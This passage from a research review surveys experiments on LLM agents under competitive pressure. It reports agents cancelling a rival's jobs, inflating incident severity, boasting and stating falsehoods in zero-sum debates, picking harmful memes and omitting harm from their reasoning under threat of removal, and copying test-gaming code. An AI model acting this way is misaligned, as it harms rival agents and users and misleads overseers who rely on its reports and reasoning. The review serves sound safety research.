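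Selection among agents that interact can have opposite effects on different models. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a donor game, where players can give up resources to benefit others. In each of ten generations, the higher-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control without selection, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies could explain the changes. The experiment measured generosity, not honesty, but its results count against the assumption that selecting high scorers makes any population more selfish.

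### Paying for the lead instead of the score

The experiment closest to a direct test of relative scoring is one by Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*. Two agents running the same model each had to complete a software release before a deadline. Each agent's instructions assigned it only its own release, but the system also let it cancel the other's jobs. Agent i received the reward

Rᵢ = (1 − λ)Sᵢ + λ[50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2]

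where Sᵢ is its own score and Sⱼ is the other agent's, both between 0 and 100. When λ is 0, only the agent's own score counts. When λ is 1, only the difference counts.

Suppose an agent's own release is going to fail and its rival's is going to succeed. With λ at 1, the agent's reward will be 0, but the agent can raise it to 50 by cancelling the rival's jobs. With λ at 0, its reward will be 0 whatever it does to the rival. The incentive for spite is about as strong as it can be, because there are only two agents and the agent loses nothing by cancelling the jobs.

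The table shows how many of 52 episodes included interference when the prompt listed cancelling the rival's jobs as an available action.

| Model | Own score, consequence not stated | Relative score, consequence not stated | Own score, consequence stated | Relative score, consequence stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

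Relative scoring increased interference in all three models when the prompt did not state the consequence, although only the increase for Sonnet 4.5 was statistically significant after Kanchi corrected for multiple comparisons. The increases were much larger when the prompt stated the consequence. The models' written reasoning also suggests that the scoring rule mattered. Under relative scoring, they cited the reward formula or their relative standing for 341 of 383 interfering actions.

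Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes across this task and another, though Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising the test, which makes its result less certain. An incentive for spite therefore doesn't determine behaviour as it would for a simple learner that only maximises its reward. The agents were not learning during the experiment, so the results show how already trained models respond to a description of an incentive. Training the newer models on that reward for long enough might lead them to interfere.

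The experiment also gave some agents unusually poor prospects. The agent that began behind did not complete its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, although simulations showed that it could have by playing optimally. In practice, it could gain under relative scoring only by harming its rival. An agent with a realistic chance of succeeding by its own work might interfere less often.

Kanchi's second task let agents do something closer to deception than cancelling a rival's job, which harms the rival without telling it anything false. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident, and a shared slot for urgent work went to the incident with the higher severity rating. An agent could take the slot from its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident.

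Kanchi added safeguards that blocked all interference with the other agent's incident but could not detect this kind of false report. In sets of 40 episodes with one of the safeguards in place, GLM-5 exaggerated twice, DeepSeek V3.2 once and Sonnet 4.5 twice. In one case the rival missed its deadline as a result. These numbers are small, and this part of the study compared safeguards without varying the scoring rule, so it does not show that relative scoring caused the false reports. Measuring false reports under both scoring rules would be easy to add and would test deception of a rival more directly than any of the sales or bidding experiments.

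### Zero-sum instructions and the threat of elimination

An agent can also behave differently just because its prompt describes a contest. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four models from different companies discussed the same question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the prompt said the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and the losing agent would leave the platform. A third version added a judge that scored each proposal for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and advised the agents on how to improve.

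A language model checked each factual claim against search results and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Ma and colleagues also measured what they call over-competition, which covers flattery, inflammatory language, personal attacks and puffery (exaggerated, unverifiable claims about one's own proposal).

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
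| Difficult search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difficult search questions, over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions, factual score | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open research questions, over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays, factual score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays, over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Unlike the sales and bidding studies, this one includes a condition without competition. The competitive prompt made agents boast more and make fewer true statements, with the largest effect on tasks that had no correct answer. Some of the falsehoods may have come from distraction rather than an attempt to mislead. On the persuasive essays, 81 per cent of the competitive discussions drifted significantly off topic, compared with 15 per cent of ordinary ones. The boasting is closer to deception, since it could persuade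 an evaluator to choose a worse proposal.

The fair judge reduced boasting on all three tasks and restored some of the lost factual accuracy on the two open-ended ones, but accuracy on the search questions fell from 20 to 10 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest the judge's feedback made the agents converge too soon and discouraged the guesses that a difficult search needs. Feedback about the task can therefore reduce misleading behaviour without improving the answers.

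The competitive prompt combined a relative score with a threat of removal, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the threat can be enough. Its agents chose internet memes to post in online communities and earned points when simulated users approved. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or presented fabricated claims about a public figure as fact.

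In the first part of the study, each agent played alone. When told they had to reach a points target to stay in the simulation, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues then tested the parts of that prompt separately on three models. A higher target alone raised harmful choices by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Adding the threat of removal brought the increase to 29.3 percentage points, and further additions, such as a history of losses, did not raise it further. The target was a fixed number, so the agents' behaviour worsened under an absolute score, without any comparison to rivals.

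In the second part, ten agents competed in a tournament and could see one another's scores. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22 to 23 per cent of rounds, took the top three places. The two that chose them most often, in 88 and 92 per cent of rounds, came last. Sakib and colleagues had designed the market so that moderators removed some harmful posts, which made harmful memes the worse choice on average for every event. The tournament therefore cannot show whether markets generally punish harmful behaviour.

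Agents chose harmful memes about equally often when their score was above the tournament's median (37.2 per cent of the time) and when it was below (37.8 per cent). If they had turned to harmful memes to catch up with their rivals, they should have chosen them clearly more often when their score was below the median.

These experiments mostly measured harmful choices rather than deception, but pressure also changed how the agents explained their choices. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme in the low-pressure version, its stated reasoning always mentioned some harm or risk. Under the threat of removal, it did so in only 43 per cent of such cases. Several other models showed the same change. Leaving out the harm could hide a problem from anyone monitoring the agent's reasoning, which is a form of concealment in the broad sense used here. However, Sakib and colleagues counted mentions of harm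 or risk by searching for a fixed list of words, and nothing in the experiment reinforced agents for omitting them.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Dishonest habits can also spread through a group without training, selection or rivalry. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Honest agents could report the bad test or submit a correct program that would fail it. Cheating meant writing code to pass the bad test, against the instructions. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated.

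Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's earlier code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated, even though the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that received the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. With only the original team and solo conditions to compare, the sentence's effect would have looked like an effect of working in a team.

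The examples in the file did have their own effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Selection spreads a behaviour only if it succeeds, but these agents also copied cheats that had failed, so selection would not produce this pattern. Like the edited tests discussed earlier, the cheating is only reward hacking unless training rewards the agents for misleading someone who relies on the results. A developer could create that situation by training the next model on the team's accepted code, and gradient training would then make a copied habit permanent.

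The spite effect, the incentive to harm a single rival, weakens as a population grows, but a larger group is more likely to include an agent whose cheating others might copy. If each agent independently has a 7 per cent chance of cheating in the first round, the chance of at least one cheater is 25 per cent in a team of four and 69 per cent in a team of 16. If the other agents can see the cheater's work and copy it as readily as Vaid's agents did, most of the team could be cheating by the second round.
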